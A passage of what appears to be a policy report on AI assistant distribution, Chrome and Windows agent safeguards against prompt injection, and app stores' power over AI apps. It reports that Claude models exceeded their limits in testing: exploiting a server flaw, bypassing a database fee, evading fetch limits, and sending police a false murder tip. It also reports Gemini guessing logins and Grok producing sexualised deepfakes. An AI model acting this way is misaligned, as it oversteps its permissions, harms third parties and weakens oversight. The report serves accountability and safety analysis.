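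Copilot's figures are just as confusing. Comscore's *AI Assistants Head into 2026 on a High Note* gives it 33.4 million American desktop visitors in December 2025. For March 2026, Comscore (2026) listed only 5 million, up 44% from February. ChatGPT's desktop figure also dropped between the two lists, from 56.4 million to 33.9 million. It seems unlikely that Copilot's use collapsed and then grew rapidly, so Comscore probably counted different things in each list. Copilot's larger drop would make sense if the first list included the versions inside Windows and Microsoft's browser and the second did not.

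### Time spent and switching

Outside estimates also have errors, but they apply one method to every product. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May, after three years, faster than any other mobile app. 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, puts ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini at 662 million and Anthropic's Claude at 245 million. Google claimed 950 million for Gemini soon afterwards, over 40% more than Sensor Tower's estimate.

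By the end of May, ChatGPT's worldwide market share had fallen to 46.4%, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. These percentages match each assistant's monthly users divided by the total for all assistants. Anyone who uses two assistants counts twice, so ChatGPT could lose share without losing users. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Apptopia, another app-tracking company, also found a decline, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later.

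Comscore's count of prompts, the requests people type, comes closer to measuring actual use. ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%. The data come from a panel of between 500,000 and a million volunteers, who may be keener on new software than other people.

ChatGPT was still growing while its share fell. Its American visitors across all devices rose from 59 million to 99 million in a year, according to Keys (2026), in *Comscore*. Claude's growth was less steady, and many people apparently tried it and did not stay. Its desktop conversations rose from 1.1 million in October 2025 to nearly 40 million in April 2026, then fell to 22.3 million in June.

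Sensor Tower also found people increasingly willing to switch assistants. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* reports that more people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of Defense in February. But people often add an assistant without giving up the old one. In Pew's survey, the percentages of adults who use each of seven chatbots add up to 116, even though some adults use none of them.

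The evidence on time spent is more limited. 凤凰网 reports that the top three assistants accounted for 89% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps, but gives no figure for each. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long in it as in the next largest AI app, and four times as long as in all other AI apps combined. Both of OpenAI's claims can be true only if the second-largest app accounts for nearly all of the remaining time. They also predate much of Gemini's growth.

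### Apple's assistant, built on Google's technology

Apple had a strong position among phone users but was weak in AI. It had offered Siri on the iPhone since 2011, but in 2025 it postponed a more capable version announced in 2024. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple had concluded that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" available.

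In June, Apple (2026) introduced the new assistant, Siri AI, as part of iOS 27, the next version of the iPhone's operating system. Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, take some actions in apps and look things up on the web. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later. Apple planned to release it as a beta in English later in 2026 and then add other languages.

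Outsiders can't tell exactly how much of Siri AI is Gemini. Apple says it custom-built a family of five models with Google. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* repeats press reports that Siri AI runs on a custom Gemini model with about 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and that Apple pays around $1 billion a year for it. Apple and Google have not published the financial terms.

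Apple has kept the parts of the product that users deal with. They see Apple's name, open the assistant with a button on Apple's phone and give it access to data that Apple's software already organises. Teece's account of complementary assets would predict this for a company that owns the distribution and can choose among several suppliers of models. Apple is also taking some of the risk that IBM took with Microsoft, because it would need time to replace technology that underlies a whole family of its models.

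Federico Viticci, an experienced reviewer who used a test version of Siri AI for a month, thought it could threaten ChatGPT among people who don't pay for ChatGPT (*Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, 2026). Its models felt about two years old to him, and he did not consider it an agent. It also had technical problems and did not yet support apps from other developers. But only Siri could work across the whole phone, and it was intelligent enough for routine tasks. Viticci made his prediction before most iPhone owners had tried the product.

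### Where a Siri request goes

Suppose someone asks Siri to find the restaurant a friend recommended in a message and plan an evening around it. Small models on the phone turn the speech into text and, if necessary, interpret what is on the screen. Software that Apple calls the system orchestrator then looks for the message in the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of the user's content. The orchestrator can also use a set of app actions called the App Toolbox. Apple says the index and the toolbox work entirely on the device.

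A model on the phone can answer a simple request entirely by itself. According to Apple's description of the five models, the basic one has 3 billion parameters. Apple's most capable recent devices keep a 20-billion-parameter model in storage and load only 1 to 4 billion of its parameters into working memory for each request.

A harder question goes to Private Cloud Compute, a system that Apple designed to run models on servers without storing users' data. Apple's head of software engineering explains this step in *Craig Federighi Details Apple's Collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. The question can go to two main models. AFM 3 Cloud runs on Apple's own chips. The larger AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud and handles complex reasoning and tasks that use software tools. Planning the evening might need the larger model. Apple continues to run its own servers alongside those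 in Google Cloud (InfoQ, 2026).

Apple had never run this system in another company's data centres before. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company tries to keep Google from reading the requests. An Apple device will trust a server only if it runs software that Apple has cryptographically approved. The processors keep data encrypted while they work on it, so an employee with access to the machine should be unable to read it. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak data if someone tampered with them, Apple requires proof from at least two independent suppliers that the software is genuine.

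Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the same design, including a ban on privileged access to running systems. Apple has promised to publish the software and let outside researchers examine working servers, which would make these claims easier to check than an ordinary privacy policy. In June, though, the Google Cloud version still lacked some of its protections, which Apple planned to add gradually over the summer.

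A user can also choose ChatGPT. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in the June test version, holding down the text field in the Siri app brought up a choice between the two. OpenAI must receive the request to answer it. When Apple first connected ChatGPT to Siri in 2024, it said it would hide users' IP addresses and that OpenAI would not store requests from people who weren't signed in. For those who connected an account, ChatGPT's usual data policies applied.

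| Where the answer comes from | What Apple can see | What Google can see | What OpenAI can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone | Nothing, unless the user shares it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Apple's servers | That its servers are in use, but not the content | Nothing | Nothing |
| Google Cloud | That its software is in use, but not the content | How heavily Apple uses the machines, but not the content | Nothing |
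| ChatGPT | That the phone passed on a request | Nothing | The request, any attachments, and the account if the user signs in |

Google can see what people ask Gemini on Android. It also supplies the technology underlying Siri AI, but if the design works as described, neither Google nor Apple can read Siri AI requests. That would protect users very well and give a regulator little to observe.

In Kraakman's terms, Apple can act as a bouncer but hardly as a chaperone. It can train the models to refuse dangerous requests, run automatic safety checks, limit what Siri may do in apps, and change all of these controls in an update. But it would struggle to notice one person using Siri to send thousands of false bookings to a taxi firm, because its servers don't keep requests after answering them. The taxi firm would be more likely to notice.

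### Which iPhone owners can choose

Siri is the default in the new app, and ChatGPT was the only alternative in June. Mendes thought Apple might add others later. People who preferred Claude or Gemini could still install those apps separately, but the apps would not have Siri's access to the rest of the phone.

Apple announced in June that it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones or iPads in the European Union when iOS 27 came out, and blamed the Digital Markets Act. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), European regulators would require the company to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI had them. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could use the same features, and asked for 18 months to introduce it. Apple says the European Commission rejected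 all its proposals, including this one.

This is only Apple's account, and the company benefits if its rivals have to wait. But the security problem is real, because a hijacked assistant that can read messages and make purchases could do serious damage. Apple planned to release Siri AI in the EU on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset, but two announcements it made on the same day contradicted each other about the Apple Watch. It also withheld Siri AI from China while it worked through regulatory requirements there.

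Europeans with an iPhone can therefore use ChatGPT's app but not Apple's new assistant, which is unavailable to them, at least for now, because of a law meant to open platforms to competitors.

### The American ruling on search

American courts have interfered less with Google's distribution. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused the Justice Department's request in the search case to force Google to sell Chrome. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because an outright ban would have hurt the companies that receive the payments.

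The ruling treats AI assistants as the next market where Google could use the same methods. Besides banning exclusive contracts, it bars Google from requiring phone companies to install Gemini to get a licence for its app store. Mehta also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could help AI companies that need up-to-date information from the web. In December 2025 he limited default contracts for search and AI apps to one year.

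Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". ChatGPT's success made it more plausible that Google would face real competition without a break-up, which helped Google keep its browser.

Google appealed the order in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states that had joined the case appealed in February. The order restricts contracts to distribute the Gemini app. The agreement with Apple appears to be different, since Google supplies technology for a product that Apple distributes under its own name. A regulator that looked only at defaults would find that Apple's assistant had not replaced another company's, and could overlook Google's larger role behind it.

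### OpenAI and Meta build their own routes

OpenAI depends on Apple and Google for its phone apps, and it has started to build its own platform. In September 2026 it introduced Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that remember earlier work and keep working over long periods. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through the user's connected accounts. At first they were available only on more expensive plans, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) reported from the event. OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, according to Fortune.

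Shipper (2026) argues in *Vibe Check* that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become an operating system for work. Other developers can now build complete apps inside ChatGPT, and it can recommend those apps during a conversation. People can also sign in to 16 partner companies' products with a ChatGPT account and use the allowance they already pay for. These are the functions of an app store and an account system, so OpenAI can set rules for developers who want to reach its users, much as Apple does for OpenAI.

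Meta, which already had an enormous audience on WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, has an agent called Muse. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported. Opening an account is a stronger sign of interest than typing a question into a search bar that happens to contain AI. But it's unclear from this number how many people kept using Muse, or how many would have found it without Meta's other apps.

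Dots and Muse would both reduce how much AI activity can be overseen through phones. When an agent sends email or makes a purchase through a connected account, Apple and Google may supply the app where the user gives the instruction but have no part in carrying it out.

### How much distribution explains

OpenAI reached a billion people with a product they had to look for, which suggests that platform owners don't always win. Pew found in February 2026 that 61% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, about twice the share for Gemini. Apple even chose ChatGPT as the alternative inside its own assistant. But OpenAI could still lose its large early audience, as Netscape did after Microsoft put a browser into Windows.

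Google's growth fits the theories of incumbency better. Gemini gained about 350 million monthly users in a year, and Google could promote it on Android phones and through its other products. But Google also released much better models and a popular image editor that year. User totals don't show how many people came for the quality and how many used Gemini because it was already there.

Owning a major platform was not necessary for Claude's growth and did not make Copilot a leading assistant. Anthropic owns no operating system, browser or social network, yet Claude's share of American prompts rose by nine percentage points in six months. Microsoft put Copilot in front of hundreds of millions of Windows and Office users, but only 17% of American adults said they had ever used it. Distribution may still decide which assistant people use when several are of similar quality, and Apple is counting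 on this with Siri AI.

Incumbents also find it easier to give AI away. When OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, it had over 50 million subscribers, so the great majority of users paid nothing. It has since begun to sell advertising. Google can use profits from its search business to fund free AI. Even so, Alphabet's shared AI research costs rose 71% to $7.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and in October it limited free Gemini accounts to its lightest model. Apple can recover its costs by selling phones new enough to run Siri AI.

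Assistant use in the United States is already concentrated. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude received 91% of the prompts Comscore counted in June, so rules for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would cover nearly all of that use. Of the three companies, only Google also runs a major phone operating system. But Comscore compared only seven assistants, and its figure leaves out AI inside search results and models people run on their own computers.

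The delay in Europe gives researchers an unusual chance to measure how distribution affects use. They could compare ChatGPT use on iPhones in the EU and the United States before and after Siri AI becomes widely available to Americans. If use falls in the United States but holds steady in the EU, Apple's control of the phone is a likely reason. Differences in language and phone age would complicate the comparison, but it would be better evidence than the companies' user totals.

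## What Chrome and Windows can see and stop when an agent acts

Google and Microsoft own the software that their agents run on, which helps them reach users and lets them put controls between an agent and the user's accounts. Both companies published their designs in late 2025, while the agents were still in preview. Google's agent works inside the user's own browser, and Chrome checks its actions one at a time. Microsoft gives an agent a separate account on the user's computer.

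Both designs are largely a response to prompt injection, in which text hidden in material an AI system reads, such as a product review, email or advertisement, causes the system to follow someone else's instructions. Researchers had already found a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft's office assistant. The risk is greater with an agent that can also spend the user's money.

### Buying a T-shirt in Chrome

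*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) illustrates Google's design with an agent that shops for a T-shirt. Chrome can observe or refuse the agent's actions at several points in the purchase.

1. Choosing the shop. A planning model, part of Gemini, proposes which websites to use. A separate check decides whether each site is relevant to the task. This check never reads web pages, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. If the model writes a web address itself, Chrome opens it only if it is a known public address, since an invented one could carry private information to whoever runs the site.

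2. Reading the page. The planning model reads the shop's page, including any customer reviews. Another model looks for prompt injection on every page and can stop the agent from acting on suspicious text. In the full design, Chrome also hides parts of the page that come from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, and lets the agent read some sites without clicking or typing on them. Google's first version was simpler and kept only a list of sites where the agent could do both.

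3. Adding the shirt to the basket. Before each action, a model called the User Alignment Critic compares a description of it with what the user asked for, and approves or vetoes it. The critic doesn't see the page. This protects it from hidden text, but it may also miss things that a shopper would notice, such as a misleading price. After repeated vetoes, the agent can hand the task back to the user.

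4. Signing in. The agent needs the user's permission before it signs in through Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the password. Someone who is already signed in to the shop would presumably not get this request.

5. Paying. Google designed the agent to ask permission before a purchase or leave the last step to the user. Parker promises only that it "will try to pause", probably because it first has to recognise that a click will buy something. Chrome's check for banking and medical sites is more predictable because it uses a fixed list.

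6. Following the task. Chrome shows each step in a work log, and the user can stop the agent or take over at any time. Once the order reaches the shop, only the shop or the card company can refuse it.

Google tests these defences against malicious practice sites it generates, but Parker gives no figures for how often the attacks succeed. The checks are part of Google's own agent, so the critic doesn't examine clicks made by another company's agent operating Chrome from outside.

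### An account of its own on Windows

Programs on a PC normally run with the permissions of the person who is signed in, so they can open most of that person's files. Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes how agents such as Copilot Actions each get their own account instead. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. In the preview, anyone who tried to shut down the PC during a task might see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC." The agent can use apps installed for everyone on the computer but has only a limited view of what the user is doing.

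An agent can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can choose to allow access always, never, or case by case. The setting covers all six folders together, so someone who wants help with holiday photos may end up sharing tax documents as well.

The separate account also makes it easier to tell afterwards who did what. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot acts under the agent's account instead of the user's, and that the user can authorise, monitor and take over its actions. Microsoft also wanted Windows to keep an audit log that would show tampering. In December 2025 this was still a principle for an unfinished feature, and the company was planning stricter rules for agent accounts.

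Microsoft left the feature off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. The administrator is usually the owner at home and the IT department at work. Microsoft was previewing policies that let IT departments disable agent workspaces with their usual management tools and follow the agents' accounts in event logs. Google similarly applies an employer's access rules to staff who are signed in to Chrome.

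The vendors can also act on many machines at once. Chrome updates itself, so Google can change the agent's behaviour quickly for most users. Google also runs the model that plans each step, and could stop it from responding. Google could therefore halt its own browser agent if a government asked it to.

### Declared functions and imitated clicks

Agents on Windows can use connectors, which are much like the AppFunctions that developers write for Android. Developers register connectors in a directory on the computer, and Windows asks the user's permission before an agent runs them. If an action called "place order" includes an item and a price, Windows could block any order above the user's price limit.

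Copilot Actions can also look at the screen and "click, type and scroll like a human would". The operating system may then detect little more than a click at a certain position. A button marked "Continue" might open a delivery form on one site and complete a purchase on another. Software can tell them apart only by interpreting the page, which it may do incorrectly, and it must also process anything an attacker has put there.

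It is even harder for the shop to tell an agent from a person. On the PC, the agent's account separates its clicks from the user's, but the shop can't see that account. Chrome's agent can work on sites where the user is already signed in, so its requests reach the shop from the customer's usual browser and login. Unless the agent identifies itself, the shop has to look for indirect signs, such as unusually fast or regular clicking. Connectors would make supervision easier, but an agent limited to them would be of little use on most websites.

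### Who receives the records

Chrome's work log is for the user. On Windows, the event logs are available to whoever administers the computer, often an employer. Google also receives much of what its agent reads, because the planning model needs the content of the page. Neither Parker nor Microsoft's support page describes a way for a regulator, an independent researcher or an affected website to inspect any of this.

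Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security. Researchers can attack the agent on their own computers, but this doesn't show them what has gone wrong for other users. For that, they mostly depend on what the companies choose to publish.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name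 and contact fields empty.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7, while Anthropic says it was October 8. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police website had flagged the tip as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, and that the tip never reached homicide investigators. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

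The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic made public on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages.

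In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and exploited the flaw to run commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

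Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip seems to have a different cause, since nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. According to the company, these actions had very little effect on anyone, and it knows of none that touched its customers' data, but nobody outside Anthropic has the records to check this.

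Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. It also built software that blocked all the described cases in tests, a modest achievement because its engineers already knew what those cases looked like.

### Who could have noticed sooner

Anthropic was in the best position to notice, since it ran the test and kept transcripts. It had also been searching its transcripts for other problems that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test environment, and automated reviews of transcripts for past escapes.

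Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) describes a much larger search. It began with four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious as the four known cases.

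These searches were mainly for break-ins, and a model filling in a public form doesn't look like one. An alert whenever a model submitted a form during a test would probably have brought the tip to someone's attention within days. An alert limited to .gov addresses would have missed it, because the police site was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com.

A browser with controls like Chrome's might have stopped the model from sending the tip, because Google's agent is supposed to ask before sending messages or taking other consequential actions. But Anthropic's test did not use Google's agent, and an automated test may have nobody to respond. A log like the one Microsoft planned for Windows could have recorded that an agent was using a browser, but it would not have shown that the agent was lying about a murder.

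The police received the tip the same night, but they could not have known that software had written it. They found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them what had happened. Their spam filter had kept detectives from spending time on an invented witness.

Outside scrutiny had already helped Anthropic find a different incident, a January 2026 break-in that its first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce said the October disclosure underscored the need for credible third-party verification.

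### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law that comes closest to covering browsers and operating systems. Since September 2026 it has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours. Google could well have to report an attack that took over Chrome's agent, but it probably would not have to report an agent that used Chrome to send a false tip if no attack was involved.

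Other laws apply to the model's developer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the law defines such incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The police tip does not seem to meet either definition.

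The heads of leading AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump in September 2026 on policing themselves. ABC News reported that Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court.

Companies therefore have a lot of freedom over what they disclose and when. During a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini guessed login details and got into the websites of three real companies. Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites The Verge. Google says the model stopped each time.

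### The privacy objection

Better records would make agents easier to oversee, but they would also contain a lot of information about the agents' users. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, has been a prominent critic of building agents into operating systems. Its encryption keeps a message private as it travels between two devices, but can't protect it from software that reads either device's screen.

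Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, argues that an agent needs access to data such as credit card details and contacts to be useful, and that any data it stores is at greater risk. In The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026), she describes this as "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system. An attacker who took control of the agent could then read messages without breaking the encryption.

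In the conference talk *AI Agent, AI Spy*, Tiwari and Whittaker also object that agents turn operating systems from fairly neutral managers of a computer's resources into infrastructure that the vendor ultimately controls. One of their examples is Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable history of what has been on the screen. In 404 Media's *Signal's President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI*, Whittaker calls it a "plaintext honeypot" because its screenshots could include Signal messages. After a backlash, Microsoft said it would switch Recall off by default.

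Google and Microsoft have responded mostly through product design. Under Microsoft's plan, an agent can't have more rights than the user. It can request access to six folders, and Signal's desktop app stores its messages outside them. This doesn't fit Whittaker's description of agents as having "effectively root permissions", meaning control over the whole computer. Google limits its agent to relevant websites and keeps saved passwords away from the model.

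These limits help most when the agent has no reason to read private messages. If someone asks an agent to answer their messages, it has to read them, and what it reads may go to the company that runs the model. The limits also don't resolve Tiwari and Whittaker's complaint about control, because the vendor that sets them can change them in an update.

Giving regulators constant access to the logs would create another copy of people's private activity for someone to steal or misuse. Reports about particular incidents would reveal much less. To investigate the false tip, the police needed to know the date, the website, the text, and that a model had written it. None of this was private information about a user. It would be harder to report a mistaken purchase from someone's own account without revealing anything about the buyer.

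## App stores as enforcers in the Grok, DeepSeek, TikTok and ICEBlock cases

The controls in Chrome and Windows mainly apply to agents that Google and Microsoft build themselves. Apple and Google also have power over other companies' AI through their app stores, where they can reject apps and updates and remove apps already listed. Apple's rules apply to millions of developers, and the company reserves the right in its *App Review Guidelines* (2025) to add rules whenever a new kind of app raises new questions.

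Governments have tried to use this power through laws, formal notices and informal requests. The best-documented case involving a leading AI company is Apple's dispute with xAI, which Elon Musk founded, over its chatbot Grok.

### Apple's private dispute with xAI

In January 2026, people could use Grok in its own app, on its website, or inside X, the social network that xAI also owned. Around the new year, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so they appeared in bikinis or sexual positions. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of them showed children.

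The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%, counting sexualised images of men and children as well. Over 24 hours, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok's account. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour between them, according to a letter to Google from the advocacy group UltraViolet (2026) and its allies.

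Late on January 8, X limited the image tool on its platform to paying subscribers. Grok's separate app and website stayed largely unchanged, Sherwood News reported. The next day, Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until xAI fixed the problem. Wyden objected that X was only making some users "pay for the privilege" of producing the images (Smalley, *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*).

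The senators had no power to penalise Apple or Google. Both companies, however, defend their control over app distribution partly by claiming that it keeps people safe. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, a statement from Wyden's office, the senators warned that doing nothing would undermine that claim in court. They asked for a written reply by January 23, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

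Neither company commented publicly, and both apps stayed in the stores. Grok rose from 44th place in Apple's rankings on December 26 to 4th during the scandal.

Apple described its negotiations with xAI in a letter to the senators dated January 30, which NBC News obtained and reported on in April. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes much of the passage. Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage. It concluded that both apps broke its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough". Apple then reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had largely solved its problems. It rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. Apple approved Grok after more changes, describing it as "substantially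 improved".

The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* connects these talks to a confusing series of restrictions that xAI announced in January, including limits on editing pictures of real people and blocks on image generation in some countries. X eventually imposed a worldwide block on Grok altering photos to show real people in revealing clothing, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

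The restrictions reduced the number of sexualised images but did not eliminate them. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that nine Reuters journalists ran dozens of prompts after X announced its new limits, and Grok still produced such images. NBC found dozens more cases over a month in the spring, far fewer than in January, but some users had learned to ask for towels, sports bras or tight costumes. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Grok's website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June, and that they disappeared after a journalist's enquiry.

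MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls Apple the instigator of xAI's changes. That may give Apple too much credit, because xAI was also under urgent pressure from several governments. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia did the same a day later. The British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced one on January 14. The best evidence of Apple's influence is that xAI made further changes to Grok after Apple accepted X and rejected Grok.

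Much less is known about what Google did. It didn't respond to Smalley's request for comment, and iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* notes that neither Google nor the senators had shared a reply from the company by the time Apple's letter leaked. Google may have put similar pressure on xAI in private, or it may have done nothing. Grok was still available in both stores on December 3, 2026, when UltraViolet's campaign director Jenna Sherman criticised the two companies in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*.

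### Why a threat can work when the app stays

Removing an app from a store usually leaves existing copies on people's phones, but it stops new downloads, which mattered a lot to xAI when Grok was climbing the rankings. It also stops updates, so the developer can't add features, fix security flaws or adapt the app to new versions of the operating system.

Apple reviews every update before release, so it can reject an update as a milder form of pressure than removing the app. A rejection delays everything else in the new version, and Apple can end the delay the same day the developer complies. Rejecting an update is also easier for Apple than a removal that would affect millions of customers, because people who use the app for harmless purposes hardly notice.

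According to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, Apple had also threatened in 2019 to remove Facebook and Instagram from its App Store after the BBC found people using Instagram to sell domestic workers. Facebook quickly took down much of the material, although its staff had known about the problem before Apple raised it.

A threat to remove an app is less convincing when the store has strong reasons not to carry it out. Removing Grok or X would have angered many users. Musk's companies were also suing Apple, alleging that it favoured ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store. Apple had built ChatGPT into Siri, so Musk's companies could have cited Grok's removal in court as another example of favouritism.

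Apple also had trouble checking whether xAI had complied. Much of Grok's behaviour depends on software on xAI's servers, which the company can change without submitting a new version of the app. A reviewer sees only how Grok responds on the day of the test. Reviewers couldn't thoroughly test for sexual images of children, since producing them would risk breaking the law.

For a few weeks, Apple acted as a chaperone in Kraakman's sense. It asked for a plan, judged several attempts and explained what was still wrong. But journalists, not Apple, later discovered how people were getting around the new limits.

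### Three data-protection authorities and DeepSeek

A chatbot app from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reached the top of Apple's US download chart in January 2025. DeepSeek stored users' data in China, and data-protection authorities in several countries wanted to know what happened to it.

The Italian authority sent DeepSeek questions on January 28. By the next day the app had disappeared from both stores in Italy, and the authority's president said he didn't know whether its questions were the reason. DeepSeek then told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the authority used its emergency powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

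South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission instead reached an agreement with DeepSeek, which accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend downloads from February 15 and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data abroad without their consent and had sent their prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores on April 28.

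On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to either stop unlawfully transferring German users' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so on June 27 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online platforms. Such a notice requires a platform to decide promptly what to do but does not order it to remove anything. A platform that ignores clearly illegal content after receiving a notice can lose its protection from liability.

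The app appears to have stayed in the German stores. One reason may be that Apple and Google would have had to decide whether DeepSeek's data transfers broke the GDPR, which is much harder to judge than whether an app creates nude pictures. Kamp had concluded that they did, but no court had ruled on it.

### TikTok and a law aimed at the stores

In April 2024 the United States passed a law against apps controlled by companies in China and other designated countries. The law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or updating TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold the app. Violators faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who gained access through them. With about 170 million Americans on TikTok, the theoretical maximum was around $850 billion, so Apple and Google had little reason to risk a government lawsuit.

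TikTok argued that the law violated free speech. The Supreme Court upheld it on January 17, because Congress had a legitimate concern about China's access to Americans' data. Late the next evening TikTok shut down its American service, and both stores removed the app.

The service returned within a day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay the ban. After taking office on January 20, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban for 75 days. Apple and Google did not restore the app until February 13, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

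Congress had not changed the law. Trump extended the delay several times while the parties negotiated, and in January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a new company in which ByteDance kept less than 20%. For most of 2025, the stores therefore distributed an app that a law upheld by the Supreme Court required them to remove, relying on promises from the executive branch.

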